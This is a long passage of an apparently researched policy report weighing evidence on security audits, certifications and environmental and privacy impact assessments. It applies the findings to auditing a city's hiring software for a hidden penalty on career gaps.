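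The survey also counted failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. That was too few for the researchers to study, so the results are about incidents rather than damage. No auditor checked the answers. The study is some of the better evidence that controls work, but it can't show whether an audit would have led a firm to adopt them.

### Does better auditing help?

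The working paper *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) comes closer to measuring the effect of auditing itself. Accountants who audit an American listed company's accounts also test the computer systems behind the figures, including who can log in and who can change a program. Those systems often share a data centre with customers' personal details. An accountant who finds that former employees can still open the sales ledger may therefore protect customers too.

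Every listed company has its accounts audited, so Liu could not compare audited companies with unaudited ones. Liu instead looked for events that improved an auditor's work for reasons unrelated to the client. One was an audit firm's first inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises such firms. Because these inspections happened at different times, Liu could compare the clients of inspected firms with those of firms not yet inspected. After the inspection, a client's probability of a data breach in a given year was 0.4 percentage points lower. This reduction is about a fifth of the average risk, or four fewer breached companies a year for every thousand clients.

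The other event was a breach at one of the auditor's clients, from which the auditor might learn what to look for elsewhere. Among the auditor's clients in other states, the yearly probability of a breach fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 40%. Liu also interviewed 36 people in the industry, including accounting partners, internal auditors and regulators. They said an auditor could help by pointing out weaknesses and by giving managers a reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives.

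The inspection result is the weaker of the two. It is significant only at the 10% level and comes mainly from small audit firms. The drop in breaches also began in the period before the inspection. Liu suggests that some companies already knew about their data risks and strengthened their controls in anticipation, but breaches may have fallen for an unrelated reason. The effect of learning from another client took at least two years to appear, so other influences could have contributed to it.

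Only about a quarter of the breaches in Liu's data involved hacking or malware. The rest involved mishandling, such as a lost laptop or a file sent to the wrong person. An accountant's attention to procedure might well prevent those, but the data are weak evidence that it would stop determined attackers.

If the results hold up, they are encouraging for auditing in general, though less so for any particular certificate. They concern auditors supervised by a public inspector. They also suggest that auditing could help the city's carers, since an auditor that found the penalty for career gaps at one supplier could test for it at all its other clients.

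### Cyber Essentials and the insurers

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers a more direct test of certification. The government created it to get firms to take basic precautions, and firms need the certificate to win certain public contracts. In 2019, Such and colleagues tested the scheme's controls on four invented companies and their computer networks, as Woods and Seymour recount. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand real ones, and 137 of these could have affected the companies. The controls at least partly mitigated all but two of the 137, or 98.5%.

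Real companies would almost certainly do worse. The simulation assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't, and it counted partial protection as a success. It also picked vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers pick the ones that get them in most easily. If attackers only ever exploit about 5% of vulnerabilities, roughly seven of the 137 would matter in practice. If the two that got past the controls were among those seven, the success rate would be five out of seven, or 71%.

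The British government has also pointed to insurance records, according to which organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims. These are outcomes from real organisations, but the organisations chose whether to get certified. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per hundred firms, careless firms make five, and the certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the certified firms will make 1.4 claims per hundred and the others 4.2. Certified firms would then make two-thirds fewer claims even though the certificate prevented none. A 92% difference would require a wider gap between careful and careless firms, so the scheme may well do some good, but the comparison can't show how much.

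A fairer test would follow firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that applied later, much as Liu did with audit inspections. Insurers are well placed to do this because they see both a customer's precautions and its later claims, but there is little sign that they have. Hanson and Straub (2026), in *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy*, searched Google Scholar in November 2025 for work on cyber insurance, external audits and premiums, and found five relevant articles. One proposed a pricing formula that takes audit results into account. Another surveyed people in the industry and found that insurers have no common way of assessing a customer's risk. As Hanson and Straub describe them, none of the five compared the claims of audited and unaudited customers.

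Audits are expensive, so insurers often rely on customers' own reports. Hanson and Straub recommend audits that follow a common framework but concentrate on each customer's main risks. They expect such audits to make pricing more accurate and lower some premiums. Insurers' reluctance to require audits is only weak evidence about whether audits predict claims well, because an insurer that requires them may lose customers to a competitor with a shorter application form.

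### Passing with known flaws

Researchers can also test certification by giving the certifier something that should fail, as Rahaman, Wang and Yao did in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). Online shops that take cards must meet the card industry's security standard, and many must pass regular scans by an approved company. The researchers built a test shop called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 vulnerabilities on and off, and had six scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning rules, and shops could get certified despite major vulnerabilities.

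The researchers then wrote their own simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real online shops. It found that 86% had at least one fault that should have ruled out certification.

An automated scan is much cheaper than an audit in which somebody interviews staff and inspects records, so a good SOC 2 auditor might have done better. The experiment also counted flaws, and nobody knows how many would have led to a theft. It is convincing because the researchers knew beforehand what the scan should find, whereas when an ordinary audit finds nothing, there may have been no flaws to find.

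Planting known flaws would be a good way to test AI ethics auditors. The supplier could make ten copies of its hiring program, build a penalty for career gaps into five of them, and send all ten to several auditors without telling them which were which. An auditor who compared only men and women would find a difference in the copies with the penalty but might not trace it to career gaps. One who sent matched applications with and without a gap would get all ten right. The city could then choose an auditor based on these results rather than on marketing, but the results would cover only the kinds of flaws someone had thought to plant.

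Even an audit done without mistakes is limited by the standard it checks against. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues examined three American standards, covering federal tax information, card payments and the electricity grid, for security problems that could remain in an organisation that complied perfectly. They read the standards literally, as a busy company using them as checklists would, and found 148 potential problems. Experts from organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own workplaces and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

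The problems varied in severity, and the researchers didn't show that any had led to a breach. They also found no clear procedure for reporting a fault in a standard. That would matter for the carers' charity too, because if a standard for hiring software left out employment gaps, the charity would have to get both the standard and the product changed.

There is little direct evidence on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate for security management. Toftegaard (2022), cited by Gandal and colleagues, studied Norwegian electricity grid operators and found that certification had mixed effects on their technical security.

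### SOC 2 reports with little audit behind them

All of this assumes that an audit took place. In 2026 American accountants began warning publicly that some SOC 2 reports are based on very little work. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for these reports. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February, describes how some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors can't sign the reports themselves, so some have built networks of accounting firms that can, and the vendors' marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

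The tools have a legitimate use, since an auditor can draw records straight from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. They become a problem when the auditor uses them without exercising judgment. Terry O'Brien, who sits on the accountants' SOC 2 working group, said that any five reports from such a firm are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". O'Brien and the other critics Journal of Accountancy quotes mostly work for audit firms that lose business to these competitors, so they have an interest in saying this. But their professional body evidently took the problem seriously, because it has since changed its own checks.

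The best-known accusation concerns Delve, a start-up that promised to use AI to get companies through compliance in days. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026. In March, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by people from several client companies, accused the start-up of faking the process. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical. Delve has denied the accusations and, as DeepDelver acknowledges, blames jealous competitors.

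If the account is accurate, it shows how a company can get a report without being secure. The writer's employer allegedly received ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, and could accept them with a click. The platform also offered a public page listing the company's security measures before anyone had done any work. That page mentioned a penetration test, although the company had only had an automated scan.

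The low price might have been a warning. The writer recalls that the quote for SOC 2 started at $15,000 and dropped to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have been paid only $30 an hour.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants relies on peer review, in which accountants from one firm check the work of another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes how the institute tightened these checks in May 2026. Because a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, a reviewer who suspects a problem should compare several, often about five. If clients with different risks all got the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests, the audits don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or let an outsider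 review its finished work. The institute also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work from 1 June.

A customer has a much harder time spotting a template. The city would normally see only its own supplier's report, so it couldn't easily compare it with a few hundred others. It could still ask the supplier how long the audit took, which accounting firm signed it and what that firm's last peer review found. For a report on the hiring program, it could also check whether the description of the tests includes details that would make no sense for a company in a different business.

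## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm that signs its SOC 2 report, and can replace it next year. This auditee-pays model is also common for company accounts, factory inspections and credit ratings, and it gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor charges the supplier $20,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for another four years. It could lose $80,000 by reporting the penalty for career gaps, and more if other suppliers hear that it is difficult to work with. It probably wouldn't lose any money if it missed the penalty, because rejected carers never see the report.

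Customers seem to avoid strict auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of how other fields organise audits, cites research on car emissions tests. Drivers were less likely to return to a testing station that had failed their car, and those who could choose an inspector tended to pick a lenient one.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on whether another arrangement works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

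Under strict formal rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

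Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
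- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both arrangements.

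Under the old arrangement, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new arrangement, that number fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 in 100. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

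Pollution also fell, so the trial provides evidence on outcomes, which is rare in research on audits. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure, the oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste, that would be a fall of about 60 milligrams per litre from an average of around 190. The legal limit is 30, so a plant could improve a great deal and still break the law, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

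The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction of about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Part of the estimated reduction also comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

The plants that polluted the most also reduced their pollution the most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. An honest audit of the hiring program would achieve little if nobody who read it could penalise the supplier or cancel the contract.

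### Which of the changes worked?

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing each one alone would have taken many more plants.

Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. It didn't jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but acknowledge that this evidence isn't experimental. The researchers also showed auditors their first-year scores, which might have made them more careful even without a bonus.

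The researchers doubt that the changes would work well alone. Without repeat checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract clients, even with repeat checks. And an auditor assigned at random for too low a fee couldn't afford to take the measurements. The Gujarat trial therefore doesn't prove that central payment works on its own. Gujarat's old rules do suggest that certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough if nobody repeats the auditors' work.

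Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that two years is a short time and that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

The same method would suit hiring software. A state agency could assign an auditor to each supplier, pay a fixed fee, and have a second tester send 90 matched pairs of applications to one in five of the audited programs. If the auditor had found no penalty for career gaps and the second tester found a large one, the agency would know not to assign that auditor again.

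### Who applies for a voluntary certificate?

The plants in Gujarat had to get an audit. If certification is voluntary, companies can also decide whether to apply, which may lead to adverse selection. Adverse selection happens when an offer mainly attracts the people its provider least wants, and the provider can't tell them from the others. Health insurance is a standard example, since people who expect to be ill have the most reason to buy it.

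Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this problem in the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. To find out how sites really behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a unique e-mail address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware. The data covered about half a million popular sites:

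| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In these data, about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so visitors who saw the seal should have trusted the site less.

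A site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has more to gain from a seal than one that everyone already trusts, because the seal makes it look respectable. If the certifier barely checks, either can get one. Edelman found that none of the 28 sites certified by TRUSTe in January 1998 was untrustworthy by later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. TRUSTe had little financial reason to reject untrustworthy sites, since it earned a fee from each site it certified and nothing from those it turned away.

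TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that all the others had to make changes first. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of e-mails a week, so a site could obey the rules and still count as untrustworthy. But visitors who saw the seal probably didn't know that the rules allowed such behaviour.

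BBBOnLine, a competing program, shows that a certifier can charge applicants and still do better. It cost up to $7,000 a year but examined applicants more closely. Its results are too few to prove that its members were better than uncertified sites, but nothing suggests they were worse. However, the careful checks were slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the privacy seal program to new applicants.

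Voluntary AI audits could also attract the wrong companies. Under California's new law, an audit can serve as evidence in a lawsuit, so suppliers that expect to be sued have the most reason to buy one. A thorough audit may force them to improve, but if the audit is weak, a city choosing a supplier might be safer with one that never applied.

### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received an SA8000 certificate, which is supposed to show that working conditions are safe and decent. On 11 September the factory burned down, and about 260 people died.

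The Italian company RINA issued the certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA never visited the factory and left the inspection to a local subcontractor that had no accreditation and an unusually high approval rate. After the fire, a federal investigation found that the factory had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Survivors recalled having to lie to auditors to keep their jobs. One worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days.

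RINA stood by its audit, citing photographs of emergency exits, and blamed the government for not following up its own inspections. The factory's main customer, the German discount chain KiK, had also relied on audits. In a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre posted as *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said a third party had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained.

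*RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that works with the victims' families, blames the incentives. Clothing brands demand safety certificates from factories but also push for low prices, so factory owners look for auditors who will certify them without expensive repairs. This is plausible, but a single fire isn't enough to show how much payment mattered. An auditor paid from a public fund could also have missed the locked exits if the owner knew the date of the visit and had told the workers what to say. Unannounced repeat visits, like those in Gujarat, would have been more likely to find them.

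ECCHR also points out that certifiers run almost no legal risk. RINA refused to compensate the families, and in 2018 eight organisations filed a complaint against it with the OECD's Italian contact point. Edelman suggested making web certifiers liable for negligence. Liability could give auditors a reason not to be lenient, even when the companies they examine pay them.

### Who else could pay for AI audits?

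Makers of hiring software have already helped set the terms of their own audits. Raji and colleagues describe an audit that HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned from a consultancy. The auditors reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Another company, Pymetrics, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask. Raji and colleagues argue that if a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not act on the findings, the audit may be no different in practice from one by the company's own staff.

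They would prefer to have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay the auditor. The evidence they collected on changing auditors regularly is mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But a study of financial audits found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge, and a new auditor needs time to get to know the company.

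Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers for audits of frontier AI: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, or the whole industry through a levy. They consider insurers and regulators especially worth studying but don't recommend any model yet, because there is so little evidence. They want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. In July, Illinois adopted the usual model, letting developers choose and pay their own auditors.

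For the hiring program, an insurer would be a poor choice because rejected carers rarely make claims. The city isn't ideal either, since it benefits from the staff time the program saves. A levy looks more promising. At ten cents per application, the city's 12,000 applications a year would raise $1,200. If a supplier had 20 customers of that size, the levy would raise $24,000, enough for the $20,000 audit, and the auditor would receive the same fee whatever it found.

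Evaluators of frontier AI also often depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, so even a non-profit that takes no money from the developer may hesitate to publish a harsh finding for fear of losing that access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their access whatever they report, which paying auditors centrally would not achieve alone.

### A board to audit the auditors

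Somebody would have to assign the auditors and check their work. Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms. It could discipline auditors, make them rotate and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, want a board mainly because AI changes so fast. They argue that publishing more fixed standards does harm because it leaves companies with inconsistent and outdated rules. ChatGPT, for example, changed its underlying model and began to handle images within a year, so a standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it could do. A permanent board would keep updating the methods and would have auditors examine how a company collects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. It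 would also give people harmed by AI a say in what auditors look for, which might get employment gaps included.

A board with good rules could still repeat Gujarat's mistake if it never checked the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their version of the board, a non-profit whose standards need government approval, could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first, which is close to what the engineers did in Gujarat. Liu's finding that breaches fell after inspections of audit firms also supports this idea, but only weakly. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint board members and reserve many seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for one government or industry to control the board.

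### The case for company-paid and internal audits

Access is the best argument for internal audits. The supplier's own staff can read the code, look up old training data and ask the engineers why the program calculates "months since last job". They can also stop a release. Outside evaluators of frontier AI rarely if ever see training data, and usually have a few weeks at most. A company-paid auditor that returns every year also learns how the company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs a lot of time to understand a client.

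Cost and speed matter too. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what other plants paid, and the repeat measurements added to the cost. A company can hire an auditor this week, whereas a public fund needs a law, a budget and enough auditors to assign. Until those are in place, a company-paid audit may be the only one available.

**Confidentiality** is a weaker argument. An auditor that works for several competitors could leak one company's secrets to another, but this can also happen when companies choose their own auditors. Manheim and colleagues note that financial auditors get extensive access to a company without making its secrets public. Auditors can also work on company premises or on monitored computers.

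Internal auditors have an even closer tie to the company than a hired firm does. Raji helped design the internal audit procedure described earlier, but two years later she warned that such audits tend to follow the company's priorities. She and her co-authors point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. The supplier's staff might find the penalty for career gaps long before anyone else does, but have no way to tell the city.

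The city could combine the supplier's own audits with outside ones without waiting for a new law. Its contract could require the supplier to audit the program before each release and hand over the results. The city council, rather than the department that saves time by using the program, could then choose an outside auditor and set the fee in advance. The council could also have the carers' charity repeat some of the tests without notice.

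## What have environmental, privacy and human rights impact assessments achieved?

The carers' charity could repeat its tests only after the city had started using the program. An impact assessment should find the penalty for career gaps earlier, while the city can still demand changes or reject the program. Governments have used such assessments for more than fifty years, though seldom for hiring software. *Putting AI ethics to work* recounts that privacy assessments followed the environmental model from the mid-1990s. Social impact assessments, which cover effects on communities, also date from the 1990s. They remain uncommon, largely because social change is hard to define, predict and measure, and anyone assessing a hiring program will face the same difficulty.

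### A duty to look

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that will significantly affect the environment, such as permitting a railway. The statement covers the expected impact, unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up.

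The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows how little an agency is required to do in response to an assessment's findings. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Its study compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It predicted that 31 of the 75 local species it considered would decline within a decade, and that wood smoke and traffic in the valley would push air quality below state standards unless somebody took action.

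Much of this harm would come from new buildings on private land, where only the state and the county could act. The study suggested measures such as limits on wood stoves and rules against free-ranging dogs, but nobody had to adopt them. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a full plan for reducing the harm before it could issue a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, writing that the statute prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency had to discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail, but it could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire mule deer herd.

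Under a law like this, the city could write that the program will reject 208 people a month because of career gaps, and still buy it.

The resort did not go ahead, which spared the deer. According to HistoryLink, the project stalled for financial and logistical reasons, and its backers gave up in 1995. Someone who looked only at the result might credit the assessment with saving the herd, but the developer's finances probably mattered more.

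The court nevertheless thought the procedure was "almost certain" to influence decisions. An agency that has to study the harm will notice it before spending the money, and publishing the study alerts opponents and other public bodies. Both effects depend on predictions that are good enough to act on.

### How accurate were the predictions?

In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking*, Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what actually happened. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were clearly close to the actual impact. Few were clearly wrong, but mainly because most were too vague to be wrong. A forecast of "some disturbance to wildlife", for example, would be consistent with almost any number of animal deaths.

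In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) examined only numerical predictions and compared each with the measured impact. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. On this scale, a score of 50% means the real impact was twice or half the prediction. If the city forecast that the program would reject 50 people a month for career gaps, but the program rejected 208, the forecast would score 24%.

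The predictions were also less accurate when people most needed a warning. Average accuracy was 33% when the impact turned out worse than predicted, compared with 53% when it was no worse. Developers' optimism could explain this, but so could chance, since a project that goes badly wrong will usually surprise an honest forecaster too.

Few predictions could be tested, which may be the most important finding. Australian developers had produced up to 1,000 impact statements in the period Buckley studied, and only about 3% had monitoring data good enough to compare with the predictions. These were mostly for large, controversial projects, whose operators took measurements to show that they met legal limits, not to check the predictions. It is unknown whether predictions for smaller projects were better or worse.

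Both studies are over thirty years old, and forecasters now have better models and more data. These don't help if an assessor writes a prediction as vague as "may affect some applicants" and nobody later counts how many were affected.

### Did the projects change?

An inaccurate forecast can still improve a project, for example if it leads an engineer to move a road away from a wetland. In *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, the Harvard law professor Lazarus (2025) argues that agencies regularly make their plans less harmful after an assessment shows them the harm, including harm they would rather not have discovered. He doesn't measure how often this happens. The supporting evidence includes an official 1997 study in which many participants believed that consulting the public had improved projects and reduced their impact, though people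 who have spent years on a procedure may well overrate it.

Researchers outside the United States have studied more cases. Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed this research in *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* and concluded that assessments mostly lead to small adjustments and seldom decide whether a project goes ahead.

Such studies can miss changes made before the first draft. A developer who expects an assessment may leave the worst option out of the first sketch, and a researcher who compares the draft with the finished project will not see that change. Similarly, if the supplier of the hiring program quietly removes the gap calculation before bidding for the city's contract, the city's form will show no change. A researcher may also credit the assessment with a change that the developer would have made anyway to save money.

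In a few cases, impact assessment has clearly influenced a decision. Lazarus cites a 1983 court decision that struck down a federal permit because of what the assessment process had revealed. The permit was for Westway, a highway that New York wanted to build partly on landfill in the Hudson River. The official assessment had described the water between the old piers as almost lifeless. Federal wildlife and fisheries agencies objected, and later sampling found large numbers of young striped bass there. The courts blocked the landfill, and New York abandoned the highway in 1985. The fish kept their habitat, so the case is evidence of an effect on outcomes, though it took opposition from experts, a new survey and several years in court.

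*Making Bureaucracies Think* (Taylor 1984) explains why outsiders had so much influence. Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and grants permits like Westway's. Both had hired biologists and other specialists to write their environmental impact statements. The specialists had little formal power, but they influenced the agencies because outsiders could sue, and they could warn an engineer that a weak statement would lose in court.

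### What the changes of 2025 and 2026 altered

The US National Environmental Policy Act did not give people a right to sue over a bad assessment. The courts created that right in the early 1970s, and Lazarus describes how a later court can remove such a right. Environmental groups have lost all eighteen cases that the Supreme Court has decided under the Act.

The latest, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had published more than 3,600 pages of analysis, including 728 pages of replies to the public. The board had estimated how many more oil wells the railway would bring and considered emissions from refineries on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court wanted both covered more fully.

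The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that the board needed to address only the railway, and that judges should defer to an agency's choices about what to cover and in how much detail. The Court called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

With a boundary like this, the city could count the carers its hiring program rejects but leave out those who no longer apply. It could also ignore other employers that bought the program because the city had.

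The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) also completed the repeal of the regulations that had guided all federal agencies in implementing the statute for decades. Those regulations had, for example, required agencies to discuss ways to reduce harm and specified what they must do when important information was missing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

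Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the most recent change, a law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Opponents of a project used to have years to sue over its environmental review. They now have 150 days, and only those who commented during the public consultation can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back for correction, but can no longer cancel the approval. Under these rules, the builders of a highway like Westway could probably have kept their permit while the agency rewrote its chapter on fish. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) reports that unions and the clean energy industry supported the law, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it.

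Supporters of these changes have a serious complaint about delay. Impact statements had grown to more than 600 pages on average and took four to five years, so Congress had already set general limits of 150 pages and two years in 2023. Lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation argue in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an essay on the ruling, that some lower courts had turned a duty to write a report into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) found that agencies won about 80% of appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, after an average of 4.2 years from permit to judgment, so most of those delays left the agency's decision intact. Some of the delayed projects were wind farms and power lines, so delay can also harm the environment.

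But Lazarus points out that the Supreme Court cited no evidence when it blamed the statute for fewer railways and fewer jobs. Neither side has a good count of the harm that assessments have prevented, so nobody can say whether the delays were worth it.

### Two American agencies and a radio chip

Under the E-Government Act of 2002, American agencies must also assess privacy before they buy or build a computer system that handles personal information. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments carried out this duty when both wanted to use RFID chips, which are read by radio.

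The US State Department planned to put a wirelessly readable chip in every new passport. Critics feared that a stranger with a hidden reader could pick out the Americans in a crowd or copy their details. The department's privacy assessment was brief and contributed little. A public consultation led to changes in the passport, after more than 2,000 people responded and nearly all opposed the plan. The department added shielding to the cover and a lock that prevents the chip from being read until an official has scanned the printed page.

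The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put a chip in the forms that foreign visitors carry. Its assessment addressed the risk of tracking, and the department stored only a number on the chip and kept personal details in a separate database. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to people and structure. Congress had required this department to have a chief privacy officer, the program had its own privacy specialists, and an outside advisory committee was willing to criticise the use of radio chips to identify people.

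A comparison of two departments can't establish which of these features mattered, and their programs differed in other ways. The tracking risk ended when Homeland Security dropped the chips in 2007 after they performed poorly in trials, not because of the better assessment. Still, both departments were under the same law, so the legal duty can't explain why only one of them took it seriously. Cities might also differ in how seriously they take UNESCO's form. One with a privacy specialist in its personnel department might use it to redesign the screening, while another might fill it in as a formality.

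### The European duty

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, goes further by requiring an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The regulation lists automated decisions that seriously affect people as one of its examples, so a European city would have to assess the hiring program.

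The assessment describes how the data will be used, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks to people and the measures to address them. The organisation should ask the people concerned for their views "where appropriate". If a high risk remains, it must consult the national data protection authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to reply and can forbid the project. The American environmental statute does not subject agencies to a comparable veto.

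However, the organisation decides for itself how much risk remains. A personnel department that rates the remaining risk to carers as moderate doesn't have to consult the authority. The regulation also doesn't require the organisation to publish the assessment, so the charity might never see the rating.

Reviews of the duty to assess privacy risks have mostly checked whether an assessment exists. In 2022 national authorities asked about 100 public bodies how they used cloud services. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 report on the answers found that some bodies had done no assessment, or had done one only after choosing the service. The United Kingdom, which kept the duty after leaving the EU, launched its Covid contact-tracing program in May 2020 without the required assessment. The government admitted this in July 2020, when campaigners threatened to sue.

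South Wales Police had assessed its use of live facial recognition, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the technology did not infringe people's right to privacy. The error came to light because Ed Bridges took the force to court. Cases like these show omissions in assessments and a few corrections. It is much harder to find evidence that people suffer fewer privacy harms where organisations assess more carefully.

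### The Dutch government and Microsoft

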